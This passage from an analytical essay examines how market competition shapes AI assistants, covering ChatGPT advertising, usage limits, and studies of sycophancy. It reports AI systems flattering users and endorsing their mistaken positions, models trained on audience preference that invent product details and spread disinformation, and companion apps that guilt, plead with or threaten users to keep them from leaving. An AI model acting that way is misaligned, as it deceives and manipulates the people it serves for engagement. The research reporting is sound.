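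Ratings do not seem to be the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training and found that the models were already very sycophantic before preference training. On a test of whether a model gives up a correct answer when the user disputes it, preference training reduced sycophancy in two families, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in the third, OLMo 3. All three families became much more likely to validate the user's feelings when they were trained on example answers.

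So a company could ignore its users' ratings and still end up with a flattering assistant. But the makers of these open models trained them on prepared sets of preferences. A company that adds fresh ratings from a popular app and picks between versions by A/B test gives users' tastes more chances to shape the assistant.

### Advertisements, limits and data

Models of switching costs predict that terms get worse once users have settled in. The most visible change at a leading assistant was the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. OpenAI announced the plan on 16 January, together with the American launch of the Go subscription at $8 a month (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States on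 the free and Go plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI later planned pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI promised that ads wouldn't influence answers and that advertisers wouldn't see conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT for Free and Go users* adds that OpenAI would show no ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics. People on the free plan could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day, but Go subscribers had to upgrade to a more expensive plan to avoid them.

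The advertisements gave free users a worse deal than they had had for three years, but they didn't worsen the deal for Go subscribers in the United States, because OpenAI announced them on the day it started selling the plan there. India would make a better test, because many subscribers there joined before OpenAI announced any advertisements. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had been selling Go in India since August 2025, at ₹399 a month.

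Altman attributed the advertisements to the expense of running AI systems. Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI* takes its title from his remark that people want a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. Expense is a good reason for OpenAI to want the money, but lock-in might better explain why it expected free users to put up with the advertisements. The two explanations are compatible, because in Farrell and Klemperer's model a company serves new users at a loss when it expects to recover the money later.

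Advertising revenue per user would help to distinguish between the two explanations, cost and lock-in. Suppose a free user costs OpenAI $1 a month to serve. If advertisements bring in 60 cents, OpenAI is still subsidising her, and cost is a sufficient explanation. If they bring in $3 and she stays although a rival would give her the same service without advertisements, lock-in is the better explanation.

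Competition may have delayed the advertisements. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes a "code red" in December 2025, when OpenAI directed its staff to focus on improvements. If OpenAI postponed ads because it feared losing users to Gemini, the risk that some users would leave also delayed ads for those who would have stayed. But the delay could also have happened simply because staff were busy with the improvements.

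Anthropic also added weekly limits to Claude subscriptions from late August 2025. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, the heaviest users, some of whom kept its programming tool running day and night for a flat fee. The cost of serving these users explains the limits well. Cost also explains better than lock-in why Anthropic wanted extra payment for Claude Fable 5 a few weeks after its release, because users had not had time to build much around the model.

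Lock-in is a more plausible explanation for a change in how Anthropic used data. In the same month, it asked people on its consumer plans to let it train models on their new and resumed chats, with the setting on by default. It would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. Long-standing users had more reason than newcomers to accept this because they had more to lose by leaving. But Anthropic offered newcomers the same terms, and better training data is valuable to a company even if its users can easily leave.

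Users nonetheless get much more for their money than they used to. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in 2023 and still did when ChatGPT Go reached the United States, but by then it included far better models. API prices for a fixed level of ability had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Users who stayed with one provider got much of this improvement without doing anything. They might have got more if they had been more willing to leave, but none of these changes gave established users worse terms than new ones, which would have been the clearest sign of lock-in.

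### Who gets the better terms

Among ChatGPT's plans, users who can leave easily tend to get worse terms than those who can't, the opposite of what we would expect if being able to leave protected users.

| Plan | Advertisements in the 2026 test | What leaving involves | What OpenAI loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Yes, or fewer messages | Stored chats and habits | Some advertising income |
| Go | Yes | The same, with a longer memory | $8 a month and some advertising income |
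| Plus and Pro | No | The same, with more features to replace | $20 a month or more |
| Business and Enterprise | No | Often a contract, connected software and staff training | Many accounts at once |

Free users, who can leave the same day, are shown advertisements, while firms that would need months to switch are not. Anthropic's change to its data terms similarly excluded business accounts and the API.

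This is compatible with the bargaining models. In the worked example, a user's share depended on what both she and the provider would lose if she left, and OpenAI loses little when a free user leaves. Business customers also pay more, employ lawyers and have legal duties to protect data. Any of these could explain their better terms, so the evidence doesn't show whether their ability to leave is the cause.

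Two episodes may show companies treating users better when they are more likely to leave. Microsoft allegedly showed its cheaper plan without Copilot only to Australians who had started to cancel, but the allegation is unproven and concerns office software. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers, who could stop paying, but not for people on the free plan. That decision could equally reflect the cost of running two models for hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing.

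Google's import tool could provide a better test. It made leaving ChatGPT easier, but in April 2026 Google was withholding it from most of Europe, so a researcher could compare how OpenAI's prices, limits and cancellation offers changed in countries with and without it. The comparison would need care, as OpenAI's advertising test shows. OpenAI began that test in the United States and then chose Canada, Australia and New Zealand, none of which was on Google's list of exclusions. The more likely reason for this overlap is that European privacy law discourages both advertisements and import tools, not that easier exit leads to advertisements.

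### Why people go back to an assistant that agrees with them

Competition is likely to lead makers to improve the qualities of an assistant that users can see and neglect the rest. This makes sycophancy hard for competition to correct, because users notice the pleasant tone but miss the bad advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models approved of users' reported actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts, although the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of them.

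In the most realistic of three experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 Americans each recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds of chat with one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4o. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one assistant was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

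People who talked to the agreeable assistant were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The increases in how right they felt were larger, at 62% and 43%.

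These participants had no stored history to lose. If they had acted on what they said, they would have left the critical assistant for the flattering one and taken worse advice. They don't seem to have known they were choosing flattery, since they called the agreeable assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one.

The study by Cheng and colleagues has two weaknesses. They asked people whether they would return but didn't observe whether they did, and they didn't include a neutral assistant. Someone who prefers an assistant that defends her to one that condemns her might like a balanced one better than either.

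*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and deciding how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an ordinary model, some chatted with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and some didn't chat at all. The ordinary model flattered people and gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, it moved their decisions away from that leaning, because it also told them things they hadn't considered. In tasks with a right answer, it made them more accurate.

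Participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. There is weaker evidence that they were also less willing to use it again, in a choice that could affect which chatbot they got later.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the conversation | A quarrel | Mostly economic decisions |
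| Less sycophantic assistant | Told to disapprove of the user | An ordinary model |
| More sycophantic assistant | Approved about as often as commercial models | Much more sycophantic than commercial models |
| Which one people preferred | The more sycophantic | The less sycophantic |

In both, people preferred the assistant that was closer to what companies already sell. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be near the level of validation that users like best. If so, competition would limit how much flattery grows, but a company that reduced it much would lose users to rivals. That level may still be too high for some users, such as someone who ought to apologise to her sister.

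Measurements of successive models fit this fairly well. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from the Gemini 2.0 score.

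Such scores depend on what a researcher counts as sycophancy, since users are often right and an assistant should then agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore labels each user's claim for whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is.

### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI's experience shows how users' approval can make a model too sycophantic. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used in training. It thinks this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

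The checks before launch did little to stop the sycophancy, because OpenAI had no test for it. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to reverse its update to GPT-4o. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first public explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

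Users therefore helped cause the problem through their choices and then helped correct it through their reactions. The correction came too quickly for cancellations to have played much part. It also depended on the flattery being obvious enough for people to notice and mock. A milder version that did equally well in the A/B test might still be in use. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over such problems even when A/B tests look good, which means overruling what users appear to choose.

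OpenAI reported that it had seen cases in which an assistant's memory of the user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. If the effect is common, the stored history that makes ChatGPT hard to leave would also make its advice less reliable. The parent with two years of family matters in her account would then be more exposed than someone who signed up last week.

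### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated how an audience's choices shape a model's behaviour. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality and all played by GPT-4o mini, read both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of them picked. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

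Researchers compared the trained and untrained models on new material and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the version that learned from comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
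| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Falsehoods increased even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. El and Zou also tested the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons.

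The percentage increases look more dramatic than the underlying rates. The best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects a change in Qwen's rate from 1.66% to 4.79%. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from two different training methods. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, so competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest.

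The audience had every advantage that the bargaining models require except the ability to check the facts. It saw two offers side by side, could easily compare them and could choose either. Under those conditions, free choice rewarded the more persuasive message, and invented details sometimes helped make it persuasive. A user who asks two assistants about a rash is in much the same position unless she can find out which answer was right.

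### What happens when a user says goodbye

The last prediction is that providers make it harder to leave. The most direct evidence comes from AI companions, which are apps that offer friendship or romance with an invented character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of records, and more often in long conversations. A company can use these goodbyes to tell when a user is about to leave.

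The researchers tested six popular companion apps. For each app, they had GPT-4o play a user 200 times, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. (The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells".) Two people then judged whether the companion's reply to each goodbye was manipulative. For example, the companion might complain that the user was leaving too soon, claim to be lonely, or hint at something the user would miss.

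The share of manipulative replies averaged 37.4% across five apps: PolyBuzz (59.0%), Talkie (57.0%), Replika (31.0%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). It was zero at Flourish, a mental wellbeing app run by a company with a legally stated public purpose.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five such replies on 1,161 Americans, who had talked to a companion for 15 minutes and could leave at any time after saying goodbye. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

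| Reply to "I'm going to head off now" or similar | Time stayed after it | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
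| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed out of curiosity after the hint and wrote back out of anger after the cruder replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. About three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

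The last column shows which of these replies competition would discourage. A company that tracked how many customers it lost would have reason to drop the pleading and the refusals, which users resent. It would have no reason to drop the hint, which users don't recognise as manipulation. The hint kept people longest and didn't make them more inclined to quit.

Eighty extra seconds is far from lock-in, though, and the audit can't show that the companies intended any of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters. A possessive reply may come from the person who wrote the character or from romantic fiction in the model's training data. The contrast with Flourish is suggestive, but Flourish is only one app.

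Studies from 2026 describe similar behaviour without repeating the experiment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with sixteen people who had a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25. Most also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their experiences online, so the study shows that such things happen but not how often.

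*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the apps for dark patterns, designs that steer users against their own interests. It counted 87 cases of misleading or hidden information and 100 of choices arranged to the user's disadvantage. Every app obscured what users would have to pay for and had default settings that made users lose money, time or privacy.

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps because they sell a relationship, and left out general assistants such as ChatGPT. For general assistants, there is more evidence that companies make it easy to join than that they make it hard to leave. Google's and Anthropic's import tools work partly because ChatGPT answers their prompts, and OpenAI could presumably train it to refuse. OpenAI's own data export is slow, but it doesn't stop users who plan ahead from leaving.

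The companies that built import tools had fewer users than ChatGPT, so they had more to gain from people switching assistants. Anthropic's advertisement about keeping Claude free of advertising fits the same explanation. It told customers about the policy so that they could choose Claude for it, and it gave Anthropic a reason to keep its word, because those customers could leave if Claude started showing ads. The strength of that incentive depends on how many of them could still leave easily by then.
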